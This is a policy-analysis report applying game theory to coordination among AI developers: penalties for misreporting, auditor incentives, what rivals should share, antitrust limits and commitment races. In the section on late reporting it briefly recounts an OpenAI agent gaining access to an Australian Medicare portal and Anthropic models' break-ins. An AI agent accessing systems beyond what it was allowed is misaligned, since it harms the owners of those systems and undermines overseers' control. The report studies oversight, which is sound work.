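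If audits miss half of all violations, the effective probability of catching a lie is only 50 per cent, even if the Commission audits every report. With a fine of $0.6 billion, such audits can deter only lies worth up to $0.6 billion, so a developer with a $1 billion secret still gains by lying. To deter it, the fine would have to rise to $1 billion, or 5 per cent of turnover. Alternatively, a second audit that finds half of what the first missed would raise the probability to 75 per cent, which is enough to deter the $1 billion lie with the fine still at $0.6 billion. But if both auditors run the same tests, the second will probably miss the same violations.

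The formula also assumes that a developer loses its gain when it is caught. If the developer has already used a concealed model to build the next one, it may keep most of the benefit. In that case p × F must be at least G, and a fine of $0.6 billion can't deter a lie worth $1 billion even if discovery is certain. The authority would need a larger fine or the power to take away the gain, for instance by ordering the developer to stop using the new model.

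### When a report is late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

OpenAI could not have reported what it didn't know between June and August. Its slow detection may be a sign of poor monitoring, but it isn't misreporting. OpenAI found out in August, and the government did not know until 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later, depending on the day OpenAI found out. A late report counts as a misreport only if the developer knowingly delayed it, for example to get past a deadline or a product launch. OpenAI's staff may instead have needed the time to establish what the agent had done. The dates alone can't show why the report was late, so an investigator would need internal records that show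 when staff understood what had happened and why they waited.

Late reporting does harm even when nobody lies. The time from June to 10 September is between 2.4 and 3.3 months, about half of the 5.7-month response window in month 24 of Gan's pause. A secret breach reported that slowly would leave the other party much less time to respond.

Deadlines that start when a developer learns of an incident give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its models' break-ins only when OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. An agreement could therefore impose two duties, one to search the records at fixed intervals and another to report within a few days of finding something. A developer that neglected its searches would then face a penalty without anyone having to prove that it had lied.

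Penalties for late reporting also have to reflect what the delay is worth to the developer. If a developer gains $100 million by withholding bad news for a month during a share sale, a fine of $1 million a day takes away only about $30 million of that gain.

### Lower penalties for developers that confess

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence. Suppose a developer that breaks a rule has a 25 per cent chance of being caught and fined $600 million. If it stays silent, it expects to pay $150 million, so it does better to confess if the fine for confessing is $149 million. The expected fine for a violation is still about $150 million, so deterrence hardly changes, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating those who confess. In an agreement between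 rivals, the other developers also learn of the violation sooner.

The reduction in penalty for confessing must not be too large. If confessing removed the whole penalty, a developer could break a rule, take the benefit and then confess, so the rule would deter nobody.

Reducing fines for developers that confess also fails when a developer still gains from its secret. Suppose a developer would have to give up a hidden model worth $1 billion if it confessed. By staying silent, it expects to keep $750 million of the model's value and pay $150 million in fines, for a net gain of $600 million. It would refuse to confess even if the regulator waived the whole fine. Reduced penalties therefore suit past incidents better than continuing deceptions, which need more audits or higher fines.

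### Comparing reports, and what happens when everyone lies

A regulator can often check a developer's report against someone else's. Chip suppliers know what they sold, cloud companies know what they rented out, and the victim of a break-in may notice it before the developer does. Suppose an auditor finds half of all concealed training runs and suppliers' records independently expose 40 per cent of them. Together they expose 70 per cent, more than the 62.5 per cent needed in the EU example.

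Developers' reports can also be checked against each other. Suppose two developers use the same new training method, and each must tell the regulator whether it produces dangerous abilities. The method does produce them, but each developer would save $300 million by denying it. If their answers differ, the regulator audits them, which is certain to reveal the truth, and fines the liar $600 million. If one developer tells the truth, the other does best by telling the truth too.

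But if both developers lie, their answers match. Suppose the regulator audits only 10 per cent of matching answers. Each developer then expects to gain 0.9 × $300 million − 0.1 × $600 million, or $210 million. Either would lose that gain by switching to the truth, so lying together is also an equilibrium. This is a particular danger when the report goes to a government that could impose a burden none of the developers wants. The regulator would have to audit at least a third of matching answers to rule out joint lying by audits alone.

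Another method is to offer immunity to the first party that confesses, as competition authorities such as the US Department of Justice do with cartels. Suppose the regulator does this, and that if both developers confess, each has an even chance of being first.

| | Rival stays silent | Rival confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer stays silent** | $210 million | −$600 million |
| **Developer confesses** | 0 | −$300 million |

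A developer is better off confessing if it thinks its rival is more than 41 per cent likely to confess. If the regulator also doubles its random audit rate to 20 per cent, that threshold falls to 29 per cent. Even a few extra audits therefore make immunity more effective, because they make the joint lie less valuable and each partner less trustworthy. Immunity alone may not be enough, since two developers that trust each other to keep quiet still gain by lying.

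### What auditors gain by looking away

So far this section has assumed that the auditor reports whatever it finds, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its income may also gain by concealing a violation. If an honest report would cost it $20 million in future fees from that client, the same formula applies, with the lost fees as G and the auditor's penalty as F. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of only $745,000. With that penalty, the chance of exposing a dishonest auditor would have to be at least 96 per cent to deter concealment. If the auditor would instead lose its licence, and with it $100 million of business from other clients, a 17 per cent chance would be enough.

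The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of air and water pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system. Auditors for these plants were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

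Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when in fact 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come simply from hiring more honest people. But the new system changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

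Bova and colleagues (2024) explain in *Both eyes open* why paying auditors for each violation they find could fail. In their model, auditors first decide whether to invest in good methods, which cost them 1 unit more than they earn back in fees. Good auditors catch 60 per cent of unsafe companies and poor ones catch none. Companies know how good their auditor is, but the government doesn't. The government can either offer a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company caught, or pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it later discovers that the auditor missed unsafe conduct.

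| How companies behave | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, revocable payment | Poor auditor, revocable payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Under the bounty, a good auditor deters the violations it would have been paid to find. Auditors therefore never profit from using good methods, and companies go back to being unsafe. Under the revocable payment, auditors profit from using good methods when companies adjust their conduct to their auditor, as in the first row. If poor auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of good methods.

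Bova and colleagues also simulate populations of 50 auditors and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. With revocable payments, many but not all auditors invest in good methods. As the last row of the table shows, once companies are always safe, auditors with poor methods earn more than those with good ones, so auditing standards can fall until unsafe conduct returns. The payments also help less with 10 AI companies than with 50, which matters because few companies build the most capable models. The government also has to discover the violations that auditors miss, so it cannot leave all monitoring to them.

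A bounty rewards auditors simply for accusing more companies, and Bova and colleagues warn that it could lead them to exaggerate or invent violations. Neither the Gujarat system nor the revocable payment rewards auditors in this way.

### The dispute over who chooses and pays

In 2026 this became a dispute about legislation. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly, but that leaving the standards to industry would let private companies make decisions about public values. They propose that governments license private regulators and hold them to public goals, and that developers be required to buy the regulators' services. Under the FRONTIER Act, which takes a similar approach, the largest developers would each hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see the developer's unredacted records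 at any time and would have to judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition will favour the most lenient ones. He and Scholl compare these verifiers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if one refused the top rating. Governments had certified the agencies too, but according to Scholl, the penalties took about a decade to arrive and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

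Defenders of the model rely on the threat of revoking an auditor's licence. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that Freedman runs and that promotes the model, says the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work does not hold up in practice. Fathom argues in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that this power separates licensed oversight from self-regulation. The earlier numbers support this argument up to a point, since losing a licence deters an auditor far better than a small fine. But if the auditor loses its licence ten years later and discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 17 to 34 per cent.

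Weil replies that the government could police verifiers only if it had the expertise to second-guess them, and that its lack of expertise was the reason for using private verifiers. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because checking a sample of audits takes fewer people than auditing every developer. In Gujarat, technicians repeated only a fifth of the measurements. But they could remeasure the same chimney with a standard method, and AI evaluators don't have a standard method. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that no firm standards yet define sufficient testing. Without such standards, a regulator will find it hard to tell a lenient audit from an honest difference in method.

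Assigning verifiers at random, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. A regulator could plant faults in test systems and give more assignments to the verifiers that find more of them. This would keep some of the competition, but verifiers would compete for the regulator's approval rather than the developers'.

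Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's plan would let developers hire their own auditors, while Anthropic's includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than mandatory checks for catastrophic risk. In September, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

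Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay the resulting claims, so it has a reason to check carefully and to charge more when a developer is hard to assess. A secretive developer would then pay higher premiums even if nobody proved it had lied. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to charge for the risk of catastrophes that would bankrupt it. For these, Weil suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the damage that any one of them causes. Each would then have a reason to expose a rival's false report, although it might still hide its own.

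California has passed two laws on outside assessment. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary system of independent verifiers, according to the office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who would license and pay auditors at the federal level as open questions for the next Congress.

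## Checking what information rivals should share

Developers also report to each other, usually with no auditor in between. Whether knowing more about one another makes the race safer depends on what rivals learn and what they can do with it. An analyst therefore has to ask both whether the sender has a reason to tell the truth and how a true report would affect the race.

### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

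*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

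Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake when

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead is 0.9 instead, the chance is 10 per cent.

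If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't adjust to the size of its lead. A team with capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), again up to 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent whether its rival's capability is 1.4 or 0.2. The leader would cut its safety level to 0.3 if it learned that its rival's capability was 1.2, and raise it to 1 if it learned that its rival's was 0.5.

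The formulas also give the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the two teams might have:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, which means both teams are weak. When they also know each other's capability, the winner takes large risks whenever the two are close in capability. If capability matters a lot (a high µ), two close teams are more common than two weak ones, so public knowledge is more dangerous. The last row is an exception because cutting corners matters more and enmity is moderate, so many teams fear they are behind and take risks they would avoid if they knew the truth.

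Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the two scores are k₁ and k₂, the first team wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead matters. A team that is 0.3 ahead wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1, 86 per cent when m is 6, and almost always when m is 20.

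In an example with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is just above 6. At low decisiveness, a team gains little by cutting corners even against a close rival, and public knowledge stops weak teams from taking pointless risks. The difference can be small, though. If luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give about a 49 per cent chance of disaster whether knowledge is public or private.

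Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But also in 1957, the Soviet Union publicly proved it was slightly ahead by launching the first satellite, and this set off a race too. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and Khrushchev's boast shows the danger of a false report as much as that of secrecy.

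Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. If competitors can match each new model within months, decisiveness is probably low, and public knowledge of capabilities should help. If a small lead lets a developer automate its research and pull away, that knowledge could lead close rivals to abandon their precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in their model. Teams in the other two models choose their safety level once and have no agreement to enforce, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach once they see it. Capability reports may therefore be harmful when there is no agreement and necessary once there is one.

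### Followers who gamble

A developer that learns it is behind may give up, or it may release a system before it knows how to make the system safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that it takes this risk when enmity is high and it is not too far behind.

The payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* show why. Suppose that if the follower waits, the leader wins safely. If the follower releases an untested system now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader wins safely. Waiting is worth 1 − e to the follower, where e is enmity, and releasing is worth 0.3 + 0.5 × (1 − e), so the follower releases the system if e is above 0.4. A weaker follower, with a 5 per cent chance of winning and the same chance of causing a disaster, releases only if e is above 0.8.

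*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, finds that the shared risk falls when a capable, hostile follower catches up. States in this model learn to reduce the risks over time, so a state that has caught up can compete without gambling on unsafe technology. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when rivals are level, because teams can't make their technology safer by waiting and can only get ahead by cutting corners. Which model fits AI better depends on how quickly developers learn to make a new AI system safe, compared with how quickly a rival could win.

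A leader could also give a follower a reason not to gamble on a dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue that technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses something by breaking it. When the prize for winning is large, whether the pact works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

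### When a rival gains by exaggerating or keeping quiet

These models assume that the information is true, but they can show who would want to lie. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If both know this, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins. If the leader convinces the follower that its lead is 0.4, the follower has less reason to cut corners, and the leader can win with a safety level of almost 0.6. The follower also gains by exaggerating the gap. If it convinces the leader that the gap is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the follower can win with a level of almost 0.6. This raises the follower's payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.6.

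Leaders therefore gain by overstating their capability, and followers gain by understating theirs. Either lie would make this race safer if the other side believed it. But each team knows what the other would like it to believe, so it has little reason to trust an unsupported claim.

Economists have found the same problem in ordinary markets. In one standard model, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. A firm with low costs will produce a lot, so its rivals do better by producing less. Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, explain Amir Ziv's result that every firm will claim to have the lowest possible costs if nobody can check the firms' claims.

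In Goltsman and Pavlov's example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each firm's cost per unit is either 0 or 2. Suppose no firm can produce more than 0.9 units and 70 per cent of firms have low costs. If the firms believe each other's claims about costs, a high-cost firm earns 0.035 on average by telling the truth and 0.069 by claiming to have low costs.

Goltsman and Pavlov show that a neutral go-between can restore honesty without checking the firms' reports. Each firm reports its costs privately, and the go-between makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies can still lead a high-cost rival to produce less, but it no longer learns whether its rival's costs are high or low, so it often produces the wrong amount. Lying now earns it 0.032, less than the 0.035 it gets by telling the truth. The method would fail if only 60 per cent of firms had low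 costs, because lying would then earn more than telling the truth.

A payment can also make a claim credible. Suppose being thought strong is worth $300 million to a strong developer, because it can exploit a rival's retreat, but only $100 million to a weak one. If claiming to be strong costs $200 million, only strong developers will make the claim. The money could go to the rival instead of being wasted, but payments between competitors may break competition law.

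Firms that can hide a fact but can't falsify it often reveal it without being paid to. According to Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, the firms with the lowest costs reveal them, rivals then take silence as a sign of high costs, and so the firms with the next-lowest costs reveal theirs too. This can fail when rivals aren't sure that a firm knows its own costs. Similarly, a developer that has never run a dangerous-capability test has a good excuse for saying nothing, so an agreement should specify which tests every party must run.

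Firms may also withhold information that would help everyone. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studies firms that each know something about uncertain demand for their product, and finds that in the only equilibrium none of them shares what it knows. Currarini and Feri explain that a firm that shares its information makes its rivals better competitors. If their products are different enough, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because all of them might earn more if they pooled their information. With two firms, this requires that a rival's output affect a firm's price less than 67 per cent as much as the firm's own output does. With six firms, the limit is 29 per cent.

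Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, shows that firms can escape this dilemma by sharing only with those that share in return. Under this rule, sharing is an equilibrium if costs rise steeply enough with output. But a firm can still share false information, so the members also need a way to check it. Vives (2006), in *The Pros and Cons*, points out that trade associations can audit what their members report.

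None of these market models includes a shared risk of disaster. In them, rivals produce less when a firm seems strong, but in an AI race they might cut corners instead. An analyst therefore has to work out how each rival would respond before deciding whether a developer would want to overstate or understate its strength.

### Four kinds of content

Capability levels are the most dangerous facts to share without an agreement, and developers have strong reasons to misstate them. A go-between can limit both problems by revealing less. For example, an evaluator could test both developers' models and announce only whether both were below an agreed danger threshold. If both were, neither developer would learn how far ahead or behind it was. The evaluator would still have to test the models itself, because Goltsman and Pavlov's method depends on conditions that may not hold for AI developers.

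Safety methods are easier to check, since a rival can try them on its own models. The more likely problem is that a developer keeps its best methods to itself, and a rule of sharing only with those that share can help prevent this. But even a method that works can increase the danger. Suppose a developer can release a powerful model with a 20 per cent chance of disaster or a weaker one with a 2 per cent chance, and chooses the weaker one. A rival then shares a method that halves the powerful model's risk. If the developer decides that 10 per cent is acceptable and releases the powerful model, the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. If the method had cut the risk to 1 per cent, sharing it would have made everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies.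 If they already are, there is less reason to hold back a partial improvement.

Reports of incidents and vulnerabilities let other developers look for the same fault in their own systems, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Developers are more likely to omit incidents than to invent them. A report can also reveal how capable an unreleased model is, or give attackers a method before anyone has fixed the weakness. A go-between that removes the sender's name and withholds technical details until a fix is ready would reduce these risks.

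A decision to stop is different, because a conditional commitment can't work unless the other parties learn of it. Faster news of a stop usually helps, although when trust is low it can lead firms to wait for confirmation before stopping too. The larger problem is that a developer can falsely announce a stop without penalty. In the stag hunt from the first section, a developer that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to pace, which gives it a reason to announce that it is pacing too. An honest developer would make the same announcement, so rivals can't tell the two apart from the announcement alone. Records of computing power are better evidence.

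| Content | Safer to share? | Why | What makes it credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Only in outline, and within an agreement | Close rivals may cut corners, and hostile followers may gamble | Tests by an evaluator who announces only the result |
| Safety methods | Usually | They reduce risk unless they encourage bolder releases | Rivals can try the methods themselves |
| Incidents and vulnerabilities | Yes, once attackers can no longer use the details | Others can find and fix the same fault | Technical details that others can reproduce |
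| Decisions to stop | Yes, with evidence | Others need the news to keep their own side of the agreement | Records of computing power |

### What developers share already

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Information about vulnerabilities and threats is among the safer kinds to share. Information about capabilities is riskier, but a warning about one dangerous ability reveals less than a full account of how far a company has advanced. The agreement does not cover decisions to stop.

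OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by testing each other's models, and they published the results in August 2025. Anthropic ran its own safety tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other. Each could therefore measure its rival's models itself instead of trusting the rival's account. But the tests covered only models that were already public, so neither company could have learned from them what the other was building in private. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which the tests did not cover.

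The main arrangements of 2026 are embedded evaluators and the outside audits under the White House Accord. Both give information to outsiders rather than to rival developers. These outsiders could pass their conclusions on to rivals, but only if the developers allow it.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "technical development". Both laws can apply to exchanges of information as well as formal deals. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that exchanging information can violate Article 101 even without a wider cartel.

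The risk of collusion depends heavily on what kind of information rivals share. Vives ranks private talk about future plans and data on individual firms' prices and quantities as the most useful to a cartel, and combined industry data as the least useful. In the 1990s, the European Commission objected to a British tractor association whose members could identify most of their rivals' sales. The Commission found that a company needed only its own data and industry totals to do business. By the same reasoning, an industry-wide summary of test results is safer to share than each developer's release schedule.

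Sharing incident reports is easier to defend under competition law. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The statement covers threats to computer networks, so it may not extend to every kind of AI incident. The two agencies also withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left US companies with less general guidance.

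Public announcements carry less antitrust risk than private ones. Vives describes a case in which the European Commission accused wood pulp producers of collusion, partly because they announced their prices in advance. In 1993, the Court of Justice held that public announcements and similar prices were not enough to prove collusion, since there were other explanations. US airlines, however, used a shared database to post future fares that didn't bind them. The Department of Justice feared that they were using it to negotiate prices, and the airlines gave up the practice in a settlement. A developer that publicly commits to pause therefore faces less of this risk than one that privately asks its rivals what they would do.

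An agreement to pause together is the hardest case, because the companies would agree to limit what they develop. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. AI developers could argue that their agreement would make the public safer, whereas the carmakers' kept the air dirtier. EU law exempts some agreements that promote technical or economic progress, but the companies would have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and that the restrictions are indispensable.

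The safety argument is weaker in the United States. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden its engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers might distinguish a narrow pause, tied to a specific danger, from a general ban on competing, but they would be taking a legal risk. A law that required every developer to pause at the same threshold would avoid most of this problem, because developers would not need an agreement with each other.

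## Testing commitments that are made early

Until such a law exists, a developer can bind itself without anyone else's agreement. It might promise to pause at a danger threshold, or sign contracts that force it to keep racing. Either step changes what its rivals do. With the payoffs used so far, the developer that moves first can receive a payoff anywhere from 0.6 to 3.2.

### Why binding oneself first can pay

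The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg worked out the basic case in 1934. Suppose two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose their output at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can commit first to producing 6 units, the other's best response is to produce 3. The price falls to 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second 9.

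The first firm gains only because it can't change its output later. Once its rival has settled on 3 units, the first firm would earn more by cutting its own output from 6 to 4.5. If the rival expected this cut, it would produce more than 3 units, and the first firm's advantage would disappear.

Thomas Schelling applied the idea to bargaining in 1956. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), he argued that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it. For this to work, the rival must learn of the commitment before choosing, and must believe that the player can't break it or would lose more than it gained by doing so. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) uses the strictest standard, under which a player can't change its strategy once it has chosen.

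Companies rarely meet that standard, so they rely on penalties. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same choice in the automatic contracts that cryptocurrency traders use. Cryptography can make some breaches impossible, but most of these contracts depend on catching and penalizing breaches afterwards. Penalties fall short when a single breach can gain something extremely valuable, as a decisive lead in AI might be.

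### Three early pledges

Suppose developer A commits to pausing regardless of what developer B does. B gets a payoff of 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by racing, so it races, and A gets 0.6. Without the pledge, both would have raced and A would have got 1.0. This result depends on the payoffs. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a credible slowdown leads rivals to slow down too. An analyst should calculate the rival's response before judging an unconditional pledge.

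Now suppose A binds itself to pause while B verifiably pauses and to race otherwise. B can no longer get 3.2 unless it hides its breach. It gets 2.5 by pausing and 1.0 by racing openly, so it pauses, and A gets 2.5 as well. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the point more generally, stating that conditional commitments, unlike unconditional ones, are enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma. By Gan's monitoring calculation, A must still have at least a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breach in time.

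Developer A's conditional pledge combines a promise to pause if developer B pauses with a threat to race if B races. The game determines which of these A would keep without being bound.

| Game | Promise: pause if the rival pauses | Threat: race if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Needs binding (racing pays 3.2, pausing 2.5) | A would do it anyway (1.0 against 0.6) |
| Chicken | Needs binding (3.2 against 2.5) | Needs binding (racing pays 0.4, waiting 0.6) |
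| Stag hunt | A would do it anyway | A would do it anyway |

In the third case, an open race is deadlier and has a payoff of only 0.4, which makes this a game of chicken. If A first binds itself to race, B gets 0.4 by racing too or 0.6 by waiting, so B waits and A gets 3.2.

This pledge also needs the smallest penalty to be credible. If B raced anyway, A would be tempted to back down, because waiting would leave it 0.2 better off than an open race. A penalty of just over 0.2 for backing down would remove that temptation. To make its conditional promise to pause credible, A would need a penalty of more than 0.7, the amount it could gain by racing while B pauses. Contracts with customers or investors often punish delay but rarely punish moving too fast, so in a game of chicken they tend to support the more dangerous pledge.

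### When everyone hurries to commit

B can make the same calculation. If both developers bind themselves to race before either hears of the other's pledge, each gets 0.4. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called situations like this "commitment races". Each party wants to bind itself as early as possible and may do so before it has thought the decision through. He worried mainly about AI systems that can modify themselves, but two company boards can face the same problem.

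Suppose the two developers agree on a joint pause if neither rushes. A developer that rushes then gets 3.2 if its rival holds back and 0.4 if its rival also rushes. A developer that holds back gets 2.5 or 0.6, respectively. Rushing is therefore better unless the developer thinks its rival is more than 78 per cent likely to rush. The pledges have the same payoffs as the race itself, so being able to commit only makes the game of chicken happen earlier.

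Early commitment can also make ignorance useful. If developer B knows that developer A has already committed, B does best to give way. But if A knows that B never reads its rivals' announcements, A can't expect a commitment to make B give way, so A has less reason to commit. Each developer may therefore avoid learning about the other just when both most need information.

B could resist by racing against any rival that binds itself to race. If A expects B to resist more than a quarter of the time, A does better to accept a joint pause. But resisting lowers B's payoff by 0.2 each time and leads to an open race with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. If A and B each think the other committed first, both will resist.

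A delay before pledges bind would be gentler. Suppose both developers must file their pledges in a public register, where each pledge stays tentative for 30 days. A files a pledge to race on 1 March, and B files the same pledge on 3 March without seeing A's. The register's rules let only the later party make its final decision depend on the earlier party's. So B can withdraw if A doesn't, which gets B 0.6 instead of 0.4. The parties could also use the month to negotiate a better outcome. If B paid A 0.8 to join a pause, A would get 3.3 and B 1.7, provided competition law allowed the payment.

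The delay has weaknesses. Developers still gain by filing first. The delay also works only if they can't bind themselves outside the register, which a company can do by signing supply contracts with heavy penalties. A developer with a reputation for never withdrawing a pledge has in effect skipped the tentative period. A pledge to pause would also have to wait 30 days, which might be too long if a dangerous model already existed.

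### Pledges that depend on each other

Conditional commitments avoid a collision if each developer promises to race only when its rival has not agreed to pause. The first to commit still has an advantage, because it can choose the condition. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs apply in each of many periods. Developer A could commit to pausing in 22 per cent of the periods and racing in the rest if B pauses in all of them. If B refuses, A would race in every period. B would accept, because it would get about 1.02 on average by accepting and 1.0 by refusing, and A would get about 3.05. Whoever sets the terms can therefore take almost the whole gain from cooperating, which Sun and colleagues call a longstanding problem in game theory. If both developers tried this, their demands would be incompatible.

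Sincere pledges can also fail to produce a pause. If A promises to pause once B has paused, and B promises to pause once A has paused, both can race forever without breaking their promises. Other pairs of pledges cannot both be kept, such as when A promises to do whatever B does and B promises to do the opposite of A.

According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Nigel Howard's 1971 work on conditional commitments avoided these problems by letting only one player at a time set conditions. A's conditional pledge worked the same way, since B only chose whether to pause. *A commitment folk theorem* lets both players set conditions and is designed to avoid circular ones. It finds that conditional commitments can bring about full cooperation in many cases where other ways of coordinating fall short. But it covers only two players who both know the whole game, and *Learning to Negotiate via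 Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require the parties to reveal their commitment strategies or even their source code. A developer's strategy for a crisis may be a few paragraphs of policy and the judgement of its board.

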